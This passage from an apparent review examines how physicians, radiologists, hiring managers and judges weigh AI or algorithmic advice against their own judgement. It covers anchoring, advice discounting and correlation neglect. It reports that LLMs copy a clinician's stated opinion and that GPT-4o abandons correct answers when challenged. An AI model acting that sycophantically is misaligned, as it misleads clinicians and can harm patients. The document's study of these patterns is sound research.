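The model gained 20.4 points from a good opinion, but the expert list contained the right diagnosis, so a model that copied the list without reading the case would also have gained. Lopez and colleagues say that their design can't separate copying from better reasoning, so the gain is not a strong argument for sharing one's reasoning with the model.

The reported figures allow a rough check on whether the models reasoned about the expert's list or just copied it. A model that used the list intelligently should have picked up the correct diagnosis more readily than the wrong ones. In Qwen3 without reasoning, the share of the expert's diagnoses that appeared in the model's answer rose by 48.5 points, while the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis rose by 44.2. The correct diagnosis gained no more than the average item, which is what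 plain copying would produce. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the correct diagnosis was probably on the model's own list more often to begin with and had less room to rise. There is also some evidence of real reasoning, since all 21 variants put the correct diagnosis *first* more often after receiving the expert's list. Copying alone wouldn't do that unless the expert's list had it at the top.

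The part of the model's gain that comes from repeating the doctor's opinion doesn't help the doctor. Seeing that opinion raised the model's score by 20 points in cases where the doctor had already thought of the right disease, but lowered it in cases where the doctor hadn't and most needed a second opinion. Averaging the two groups makes sharing an opinion with the model look more helpful than it is.

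### Telling the model that you are unsure

The simplest remedy that Lopez and colleagues tried was to put a sentence beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the doctor's opinion. They tested it on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without the sentence, a misleading opinion reduced GPT-5's rate of listing the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding the sentence eliminated that drop. Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 70.5% to 67.3% with a misleading opinion, but rose to 73.0% when the sentence was added. All three models still benefited from a good opinion when it followed the sentence.

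Adding the sentence is only a partial remedy. In GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, it did little to bring the correct diagnosis back to the top of the list, where a busy doctor would notice it. It also didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Doctors who are confidently wrong need the sentence most but have no reason to write it. Doctors could add it every time, since it did no harm when the opinion was right, but leaving the opinion out of the first message is simpler.

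Some doctors will instead argue with the model after it has answered. The study tested this by challenging wrong answers with a case for the correct diagnosis, and correct answers with a case for a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o backed down in 100% of the first kind of exchange and 97% of the second, so a doctor who wins an argument with it learns almost nothing about who was right. GPT-5 with reasoning backed down in response to about 27% of correct challenges and about 6% of wrong ones. Its backing down is more informative because it is roughly four times as likely when the doctor is right, but the model still kept its wrong answer in nearly three quarters of the cases where the challenge was correct.

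### A trial in both orders

If a doctor's opinion biases the model's, the doctor could ask the model first, but the model's answer might then anchor the doctor. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders in 70 US physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. It used the vignettes and marking scheme of the 2023 diagnostic trial, and a version of GPT-4 given detailed instructions for working with a clinician.

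In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the case into the system, read its five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, and then wrote their answer. In the AI-second group, physicians first wrote an answer using their usual resources. They then pasted in the case and their answer, read the system's analysis, and revised or kept their answer. The system could also combine the two assessments in a table showing each candidate diagnosis, whether the clinician, the AI or both had proposed it, and a short critique.

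Physicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave its opinion second, and 75% with only their usual resources. The AI alone averaged 87% on a sample of 30 answers, with a median of 89.5%, and neither assisted group's scores differed significantly from the AI's.

This is a big change from 2023, when doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on the same cases and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The AI was no better than before, so the way doctors used it must have improved. This time, a facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the full case, experts supplied the instructions to the AI, and only 8% of the participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The trial can't show which of these differences mattered, but it does show that doctors can get close to the score of a GPT-4-era model when someone else handles the prompting.

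The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's own answers before they saw the AI, not from a separate control group, so part of their rise to 82% could be due to a second look. They seem to have made a real effort the first time, since unassisted doctors scored almost the same, 74%, in 2023.

The trial is much less informative about which order is better. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, it scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). But the AI-second group saw the synthesis straight away, while the AI-first group could choose whether to look at it, so either difference could come from the order, the synthesis or both.

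The AI's own analysis also differed between the groups, even though it was instructed to finish an independent assessment before considering the physician's answer. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group and found that the AI had listed all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases. In the AI-first cases, where it had not seen any clinician's answer, it listed all three of a matched clinician's diagnoses in only 3%. The AI-second physicians therefore got a second opinion that partly repeated their own. The AI-first group may have done better because doctors anchored on a strong answer, or because the answer they received was less influenced by a clinician's.

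A cleaner trial would generate the AI's answers in advance from the case alone, then randomly assign both the order and the synthesis.

### Earlier experiments on order

Experiments with older AI systems, which can't copy the user's opinion, show more clearly how order affects people. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An image-recognition system flagged any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, and the other eight saw them only after recording a provisional answer.

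Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, against 65% for those who judged first. Some of this agreement would have happened anyway, because flagged findings are often real. So Fogliato and colleagues compared findings just above and just below the 60% threshold for a flag, which should differ little except for the flag. At the threshold, the chance that a radiologist reported a finding rose by 24 percentage points in the group that saw flags from the start and by 11 in the group that judged first. The 13-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much more a flag influences radiologists when they see it before judging. This effect was weak for findings that threatened the animal's life, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

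The group that judged each case before seeing the AI's judgement anchored on their own first opinion and hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 judgements, and revised only 5% of those in which they had initially disagreed with the AI.

Neither order was clearly more accurate. The AI was right on 94% of findings, the group that saw its answers first on 91%, and the other group on 90%. Only 7% of the findings were present, so answering "absent" every time would have scored 93%, more than either group. On findings where experts usually agree, seeing the AI's answers first raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong.

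That trade-off may explain why studies disagree about whether AI advice should come before or after a professional's own judgment. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* found that physicians diagnosed best, and were better at telling right advice from wrong, when the advice came after their own first diagnosis. The physicians thought aloud as they worked, and those who diagnosed first studied the case more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's explanations. Thinking aloud may itself have encouraged that care, so radiologists working through a stack of images might not show the same benefit.

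The clearest recent evidence comes from a study of student teachers in China. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested them on 12 classroom problems with AI-written advice. Half of the advice was right, and half contained a plausible mistake. When the advice was wrong, those who answered before reading it got 53.5% right, compared with 37.3% for those who read it first. When the advice was right, the scores were 65.2% and 66.2%, which was not a significant difference.

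So the better order depends on how often the AI is wrong. Judging first gained 16.2 points on bad advice and cost 1.0 point on good advice. If a share q of the advice is wrong, the average benefit of judging first is

16.2 × q − 1.0 × (1 − q)

which is positive when q is above about 6%. This threshold is very uncertain. The data are also compatible with a loss of around 12 points on good advice, and then judging first would pay only if more than two fifths of the advice were wrong. Half of Yan's advice was wrong by design, so his participants had unusually good reason to be careful. For a model that is right nine times in ten, as GPT-4 nearly was by score on the six vignettes, reading the AI first could easily give the better average.

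Anchoring on an AI's answer is not always a mistake. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI's estimate influenced their final answer almost as much as their own earlier estimate did, and its influence was greater under time pressure. Their accuracy generally improved, but in about 7% of decisions a wrong suggestion from the AI overturned a correct assessment. Anchoring is harmful when people still move strongly towards the AI's answer despite having good evidence that it is wrong.

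### When the evidence contradicts the label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested that situation with 223 people who identified themselves as physicians. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

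The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The effectiveness of a drug is

recovery rate with the drug − recovery rate without it

so the correct rating was 50 out of 100 for both groups. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 69.5 and 51.

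In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients with the favourable label and 37% of the rest, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively.

The first result is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems. Each physician treated about 27 patients with the favourable label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, chance can easily shift the difference between two recovery rates by 28 percentage points in either direction, so the equal rates they observed could not rule out a moderate real difference between the groups. It was therefore reasonable to keep some trust in a label from a system that might have learned from thousands of patients. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been sensible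 for an unfamiliar disease.

That defence doesn't work for the second experiment. Even for the favourably labelled patients, few of whom went untreated, chance would rarely make a useless drug look more than 40 points effective, and the physicians' average rating was 68. Part of that overestimate reflects people's tendency to credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway, but the experiment had no group without labels to show how large this error would have been. The labels clearly caused the 20-point difference between the two groups of patients. The same researchers had earlier found similar behaviour in members of the public who saw labels that were not attributed to an AI, so the effect may have more to do with labels than with AI.

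The experiments also show how a first opinion can keep people from seeing evidence against it. Physicians who believed the label gave the drug to nearly all the "sensitive" patients, so they rarely saw the untreated recoveries that could have changed their minds. In a hospital, the first diagnosis similarly influences which tests a doctor orders. If that diagnosis is wrong, the doctor may never order the test that would show the error.

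### Keeping the two opinions apart

A doctor can form an independent opinion without anchoring the model by writing down a diagnosis first and then giving the model only the case. The nephrology trial with GPT-5 separated the two opinions in much this way, but participants whose first answer was wrong still failed to adopt the AI's correct answer about half the time.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their first answer. They kept that answer 84% of the time when it was right and the AI was wrong, but also 41% of the time when it was wrong and the AI was right. Committing to an answer first protects people from bad advice, but it also leads them to defend wrong answers against good advice.

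## Discounting advice that conflicts with one's own view

Adam Rodman, a Boston physician who helped design the 2023 diagnostic trial, also saw doctors defending their first answers in the trial's chat logs. "They didn't listen to AI when it told them things they didn't agree with," he said, according to Medical Brief.

This is Rodman's impression, not a measured result of the trial. The physicians with GPT-4 did not record a diagnosis before consulting it, so their answers can't show how often it contradicted them or how often they then changed their minds. Rodman's account is also somewhat hard to reconcile with Jonathan Chen's reading of the same logs, though the two men may have noticed different doctors. If most of the doctors asked only narrow questions, as Chen thought, GPT-4's replies would have given them little to disagree with.

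Still, Rodman's impression is plausible. In the nephrology trial, where researchers did record first answers, participants who started out wrong switched to GPT-5's correct diagnosis less than half the time. Psychologists were measuring the same tendency with human advisers long before chatbots existed.

### How far people move towards advice

In the standard experiment, a person estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

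weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of a blood clot at 40%, an adviser says 60%, and the doctor settles on 46%. The doctor has moved 6 of a possible 20 points, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if the doctor had ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor had adopted it completely. If the two people are about equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, a weight near 0.5 works best on average, because some of their errors cancel out.

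People usually revise their opinions too little in response to advice, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called egocentric discounting. They measured how much weight participants gave advice in three studies and how much participants would pay for it in a fourth. Participants could tell good advice from poor, but they gave too little weight to both.

In Yaniv's (2004) *Receiving Other People's Advice*, 30 students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their own answer and one from a student picked at random from an earlier study, and could revise. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. The advisers were slightly more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 50 years against 56. Even so, the average weight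 of advice was only 0.27, meaning that participants moved about 27% of the way from their own answer to the adviser's, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than halfway.

The article's sample question shows how discounting advice this way can make an estimate less accurate. The participant first guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the adviser guesses 1830. It opened in 1869. Someone who gives the advice a weight of 0.27 would answer 1885, which is 16 years off, while someone who averages the two guesses would be within two years.

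Most questions are less clear-cut, and the students lost little by discounting the advice. Their average error fell from 56 to 45 years after they saw it. Yaniv calculated that the best weight to give the advice was 0.44 on average, 0.17 more than the students gave it, but that adding 0.17 to the weight in every answer would have reduced the error by only another one to three years. So when an adviser is about as good as you are, most of the benefit comes from giving the advice some weight. Discounting does much more harm when the adviser is far better.

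Researchers soon ran many of these experiments, which Bonaccio and Dalal reviewed in *Advice taking and decision-making* (2006). In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues put the typical weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3. The average across later experiments is probably nearer 0.4, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the task.

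Although the average weight on advice was 0.27, the students mostly either stayed close to their own answer or moved close to the advice. The weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of their answers, 0.7 or more in 22%, and between those values in the other 20%. This makes the experiments more relevant to diagnosis than they look, since a doctor choosing between internal bleeding and cholesterol embolism can't settle on a point in between.

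### Why people favour their own answer

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but get only a number from the adviser. If they weigh each opinion by the reasons they can find for it, their own will normally win, even if they aren't vain. If this is right, people who know more should discount advice more, because they can think of more support for their own view. As predicted, the half of the students whose first answers were more accurate gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half.

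Another experiment supports this explanation. In Yaniv et al. (2012), people who saw others' estimates without first forming their own used them in a largely unbiased way. Already having an opinion seems to cause much of the bias. People who have one tend to give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two or eight. A doctor who gets the same diagnosis from three chatbots may therefore be hardly more likely to change their mind than after asking one.

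Trouche and colleagues tested whether people discount advice because they have reasons for their own opinion or just because the opinion is their own. They asked people online to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them each of their answers next to another participant's and let them revise. On one or two questions, the researchers switched the labels, so that the participant's real answer appeared as someone else's advice and a different number appeared as the participant's own. The researchers excluded the 16% to 32% of people who said afterwards that they had noticed.

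If people stuck to an answer because they remembered the reasons for it, they should have moved most of the way to the "advice" on these questions, since that was the answer their reasons supported. The weight they gave it should have been well above 0.5, but it never was.

| Experiment | Weight given to genuine advice | Weight given to one's real answer when labelled as advice |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary number labelled as one's own | 0.23 | 0.39 |
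| One's answer to another question labelled as one's own | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| The same, with both numbers changed by one year | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| The same, with instructions to answer quickly | 0.16 | 0.22 |

People favoured whichever number they believed was theirs. The weights in the last column are higher than those for genuine advice, at least in the first three experiments, so people's real answers still had some influence on them. Trouche and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since people find a statement more believable when they have met it before. Remembering some of their original reasons would have the same effect.

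People could also invent reasons for the false answer on the spot. The last experiment was meant to rule this out by hurrying them, but they still took 5.4 seconds to answer, down from 6.3, so it is a weak test. Guessing life expectancy in Brazil takes a few seconds and little reasoning, whereas a doctor who has spent ten minutes assembling the case for internal bleeding has real arguments to remember. The experiments show that people defend an answer even without such arguments, so the doctor's reasoning probably adds to a bias that would exist anyway.

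Overconfidence is the most common explanation in discussions of the diagnostic trial. Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error in Rotterdam, told the New York Times that people are generally overconfident when they think they are right. Laboratory evidence indicates that overconfidence is a secondary cause. In a study by Soll and Mannes that Trouche and colleagues describe, people rated their own ability above their advisers', but they still gave their own answers too much weight after the researchers accounted for the inflated ratings.

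People have some sense of how much they know, since the weaker students in Yaniv's study gave advice more weight. Trouche and colleagues found no link between accuracy and the weight people gave advice. This may be because their questions were about life expectancy, which almost everyone knows roughly, while Yaniv's were about history, where knowledge varies more.

### Judging advice by whether it agrees

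People also use their own opinion to decide whether the adviser is any good. If you think a town is 10 miles away and someone says 15, you might adjust your guess, but if they say 80, you will probably conclude that they are confused.

Yaniv tested whether people give advice less weight when it is further from their own answer. The study gave 48 people advice that was near to, moderately far from or very far from their first answers. Among the better-informed half, the weight of advice fell from 0.33 for near advice to 0.17 for far advice. The less-informed half showed no such drop and gave even far advice a weight of 0.49. In another study, with 76 people, the advice was the person's own answer plus or minus a fixed number of years. The weight fell with distance in both halves, from 0.31 to 0.23 among the better-informed and from 0.38 to 0.30 among the less-informed.

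Well-informed people were mostly right to discount advice that was far from their own answers. When two answers are far apart, at least one must be badly wrong, and the better-informed person's is less likely to be. In the study of 48 people, the well-informed participants' first answers were off by 35 years on average, and the far advice was about 94 years away from participants' answers. Advice that far from a fairly accurate answer must itself be off by roughly 60 years or more, so it deserved little weight.

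The same habit does harm when the adviser is more accurate than the person being advised. In the nephrology trial, GPT-5 was right about three times as often as participants were before seeing its suggestions. When the two disagreed completely, the specialist was much more likely to be wrong. But specialists are used to knowing more about kidneys than the people around them, and they carry over to a chatbot a habit that has worked with junior colleagues for years.

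People can, however, tell good advice from bad to some extent. In Yaniv's last study, half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half pointed away from it, and participants gave more weight to the helpful half. Better-informed participants gave moderately distant advice a weight of 0.33 when it was helpful and 0.23 when it wasn't. They had no feedback, so presumably some of the helpful dates seemed familiar.

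Trouche and colleagues explain the whole pattern in evolutionary terms. Other people's interests rarely match ours exactly, so we benefit from being wary of their advice unless we trust them or they give us a good argument. If so, chatbots should be more persuasive than the advisers in these experiments, who gave only a number, because chatbots can explain their advice. Explanations may well help, but Rodman's doctors remained unpersuaded by a system that writes out its reasoning by default.

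### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

Everything so far concerns human advisers. Two well-known lines of research seem to disagree about whether people treat algorithms better or worse.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to bet a bonus on the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had watched it beat the human. People forgave the human's mistakes more readily than the model's.

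In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people the same numerical advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Members of the public moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

The two results are compatible because Logg's participants had no reason to doubt the algorithm, while Dietvorst's had just seen it fail. Yaniv and Kleinberger similarly found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Doctors who use chatbots regularly are more like Dietvorst's participants. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026, and most had caught an LLM making something up, such as a nonexistent reference.

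The two studies also compare different things. Logg and colleagues mainly compared an algorithm with another person, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. A professional using a chatbot is almost always weighing its advice against their own judgement. They can trust the chatbot more than a colleague and still trust themselves more than either.

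They tested national security professionals who make forecasts as part of their work. These professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. They moved less towards the algorithm's advice than members of the public did, and were less accurate as a result. This looks like ordinary egocentric discounting by people who are very confident in their own opinions, rather than a special dislike of machines.

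Algorithm aversion appears in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among highly expert people, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in the medical journal JAMA by Emanuel and three colleagues. The 75% figure is a count of studies and doesn't measure the size of the effect. People also discount human advice, so a study can show a distinct aversion to algorithms only if it tests the same advice from a human. Emanuel and colleagues use the figure to argue that AI alone may soon outperform doctors who use it. Two of the four have commercial positions in autonomous care, as epocrates notes.

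If doctors distrusted machines specifically, they might trust them more as the machines built up a good record, but a better model won't help much by itself if doctors discount anyone who disagrees with them.

### Checking the AI against what one already knows

Doctors describe this as checking rather than stubbornness. *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (Kerman, Siden and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 22 US physicians about using ChatGPT-4, probably the same interviews that produced the four input types. The physicians saw themselves as a filter, using their own knowledge and experience to decide which of the chatbot's large volume of information was relevant. Their trust in an answer depended on what they already knew about the subject, and they were warier when the chatbot gave no references.

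Checking a chatbot's answer against your own knowledge sounds responsible and does catch errors, but the check is only as good as that knowledge. Suppose the doctor treating the man with cholesterol embolism wrongly believes that this complication appears within hours of the procedure. When the chatbot suggests cholesterol embolism, the doctor remembers that the pain began several days later and rejects the correct diagnosis, believing the chatbot has made an error.

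A simple calculation shows how much a strict version of the filter costs. Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions, of which a doctor would get 80 right and an AI 90, with unrelated mistakes:

- On 72 questions both are right, and on 2 both are wrong. They agree, so the check passes.
- On 8 questions the doctor is right and the AI wrong. The check fails, and the doctor correctly rejects the AI's answer.
- On 18 questions the doctor is wrong and the AI right. The check fails here too, and the doctor rejects a correct answer.

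The doctor ends up with 80 right answers, exactly as many as without the AI. Someone who accepts only advice that matches their existing belief always ends up with that belief, so the doctor would still get 80 right if the AI were 99% accurate. The doctor also had the satisfaction of seeming to catch the AI in a mistake 26 times, but was right about only 8 of them.

Doctors gain something from AI because they don't have a firm belief about everything. Many diagnoses are hard to think of but easy to recognise. A doctor who hasn't considered cholesterol embolism may see at once that it explains a patient's kidney and leg problems and their timing, and the doctor's own knowledge then helps them accept the right answer. Judging advice against one's own knowledge therefore works well when the doctor has forgotten or overlooked something, but fails when the doctor believes something false.

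Fourteen of the 17 German trainees used AI as a source of ideas, typically to see which diagnoses they had missed. One told Dreher and colleagues, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Trainees with that attitude can benefit when they recognize a suggestion as right, but not when they are wrong and need persuading. Nine used AI to verify an assessment they had already made, and one of these admitted to mostly wanting it confirmed. Another trainee pointed out that you need a certain amount of knowledge to notice that an AI is wrong, which is also true of noticing that it is right.

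Doctors can escape this circle by checking the disputed point against something other than their own memory. The trainees said they did this often, and the strategy they mentioned most was comparing the answer with guidelines and other established resources. In the example, a quick look at a textbook would show that symptoms of cholesterol embolism can start days after a procedure. But some trainees said that when they couldn't resolve a contradiction, they disregarded the AI's output and kept their own view. These are also self-reports, and nobody observed how often the trainees looked things up or whether they checked answers they liked as carefully as answers they didn't.

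### Hiring managers who overrule a test

Doctors working on vignettes for an hour may behave differently from professionals whose decisions have consequences. Two studies by economists use records of real decisions in which professionals could overrule an algorithm. Both algorithms produced only a score, with no argument that a professional could assess, and neither was an LLM.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test with questions on skills, personality and job scenarios. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted success in earlier workers. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they liked.

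Workers hired with the test's help stayed roughly 25% longer than comparable workers hired without it, in jobs where half of all workers who left had gone within about three months. But managers often made exceptions, for instance by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers have more chances to do this in some applicant pools than in others, so Hoffman and colleagues divided the number of times a manager passed over a higher-rated applicant for a lower-rated one by the largest number possible in that pool. This rate averaged 22%.

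A manager might have good reasons to overrule the test, since an interview can reveal things that a questionnaire can't. Hoffman and colleagues couldn't directly observe what managers knew, but they reasoned that if managers made exceptions only when they knew better, those who made more of them should end up with better workers. Instead, among the 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with workers staying 6% to 7% less time in the job, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location.

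That comparison could be misleading, because some managers may have had weaker green applicants to choose from. So the researchers also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. If managers were right to make these exceptions, the lower-rated workers they hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, the passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that difference could be due to chance. The gap was clearer when managers had hired a red first. The greens they had passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red, and the yellows about 12% longer.

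The data don't include job offers, so if every green applicant turned the job down, hiring a yellow would look like an exception when it wasn't. The main result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. They also checked whether managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity. They had output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired faster workers.

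The study reports that exceptions did worse than the test on average, but not what share of them beat it. It also can't separate mistaken judgement from favouritism. A manager who hires someone for sharing a hobby isn't discounting advice in Yaniv's sense, since that manager may know that the green applicant would stay longer. Doctors diagnosing a vignette have no such motive, so the hiring result probably overstates how much of their behaviour comes from poor judgement alone.

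### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail decisions are a purer test because the law gives judges a narrow goal, which is to release most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large US city where judges see an algorithm's risk score and recommendation for each defendant and often override the recommendation. The data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

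Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because releasing more people leads to more misconduct however well you choose them, which would make a direct comparison between a lenient judge and a strict algorithm unfair. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers compared the outcome with what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

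To estimate how much misconduct there would be if every defendant below a given risk score went free, the researchers needed to know how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and lenient judges release some people like those whom strict judges detain. The researchers therefore based their estimate on how misconduct changes from strict judges to lenient ones. Several versions of the estimate gave similar results.

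On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. These figures describe each judge's overall record, so even a judge who did badly overall will sometimes have been right to disagree.

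The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To find out whether they were using facts that the algorithm lacked, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the recorded information alone. The successful judges did better than the model of their decisions, so the information they used from outside the record must have been useful. The other judges did worse than their model and would have made better decisions by ignoring such information.

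The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the good judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money. The two groups didn't differ in experience, but the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

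Private information is a valid reason to overrule an algorithm, though most of the judges who had it used it badly. Evidence on doctors who depart from written guidelines is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation had no measurable justification, and another in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other patients did, perhaps because they had better information.

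Private information about the patients can't explain why participants in the nephrology trial turned down correct answers. They worked from written cases about patients they had never met, whereas a judge sees the defendant in court and a doctor on a ward can see that a patient looks worse than the notes suggest. The participants could still draw on years of experience with kidney patients.

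## How much weight the AI's answer gets and should get

Radiologists are in a position more like the judges'. They usually have the patient's history, which an AI that reads only images lacks, so they have a good reason not to adopt its answer outright. Ideally they would combine their own knowledge with the AI's findings, giving each the right weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, latest version August 2026) tested how well they do this.

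### An AI that beat most radiologists but didn't help them

The 227 participants were professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. They read chest X-rays of 324 past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's history added, or with both added. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

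The AI was CheXpert, an image-recognition system from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible finding, without reasons. Before starting, participants looked at 50 sample cases with its predictions and had to answer questions, including whether the AI had seen the patient's history. For each patient, they then gave their own probability for each finding and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

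Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers had five experienced chest radiologists judge every case and counted a finding as present if the average probability they gave was above 50%. The two broad findings in the main analysis are cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one random patient with a finding and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the right patient 85% of the time. A statistical formula that combined its prediction with a radiologist's own reading did so 88% of the time, so using both could have improved on either alone.

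On average, the AI did not make the participants more accurate. With only the X-ray, their probabilities were off by 0.226, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is as wrong as possible. Seeing the patient's history reduced this error by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions raised it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so an improvement of more than about 2% is unlikely. The participants did take the AI into account, since their probabilities moved about 18% closer to its own. Offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference.

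The average effect is near zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave a middling one. The AI also appeared to help radiologists who had been unsure and to harm those who had been confident that nothing was there. The evidence for this second pattern is weaker, because people who make an extreme judgement tend to make a less extreme one the next time, even without AI.

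The claim that the AI beat most radiologists depends heavily on using the five experts as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the average judgement of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of them. The best combination still beat more than 60%, so a gain was still possible, but the participants didn't achieve it.

### Moving in the wrong direction

Mostly ignoring an AI could explain why people fail to benefit from it, but not how extra information could make them worse. To find out, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source.

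Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule into addition, which makes it easier to talk about weights. A log-likelihood ratio is positive when evidence favours "yes", negative when it favours "no", and close to zero when it says little either way. The researchers described each radiologist's final opinion as

log odds with the AI = d × log odds from own reading + b × AI's log-likelihood ratio

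If a radiologist combines their own reading with the AI's prediction perfectly, b and d are both 1, and the AI's ratio includes only what the AI adds to that reading. The 68 radiologists who read the same X-rays with and without the AI gave their own reading an estimated weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction 0.26.

Professionals do worse with an AI than without it only if they change their estimates too much or in the wrong direction. Giving the AI too little weight can't cause this. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 40% likely, should move to 60% after seeing the AI's prediction, and moves only to 45%. The move is too small but in the right direction, so if it changes the radiologist's decision, the change is for the better.

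That can happen through correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients. A radiologist reads an X-ray and estimates a 40% chance that the finding is present, and the AI estimates 30%. Taken alone, the AI's answer is evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, because 30% is twice the usual rate. If the AI had relied on something the radiologist hadn't seen, such as a blood test, the radiologist should raise the estimate to 62%. But the AI used the same image and probably relied on the same cloudy patch, so its 30% adds almost nothing and, if anything, suggests that 40% was a little high. A radiologist who overlooks the shared evidence and applies the estimated weights raises the estimate to 47%.

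Participants in the experiment showed this pattern when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%. On average, they raised their own probability, although someone combining the evidence correctly would have lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the formula, and the one with correlation neglect fitted far better than the two without it. They estimate that neglecting the overlap points radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings.

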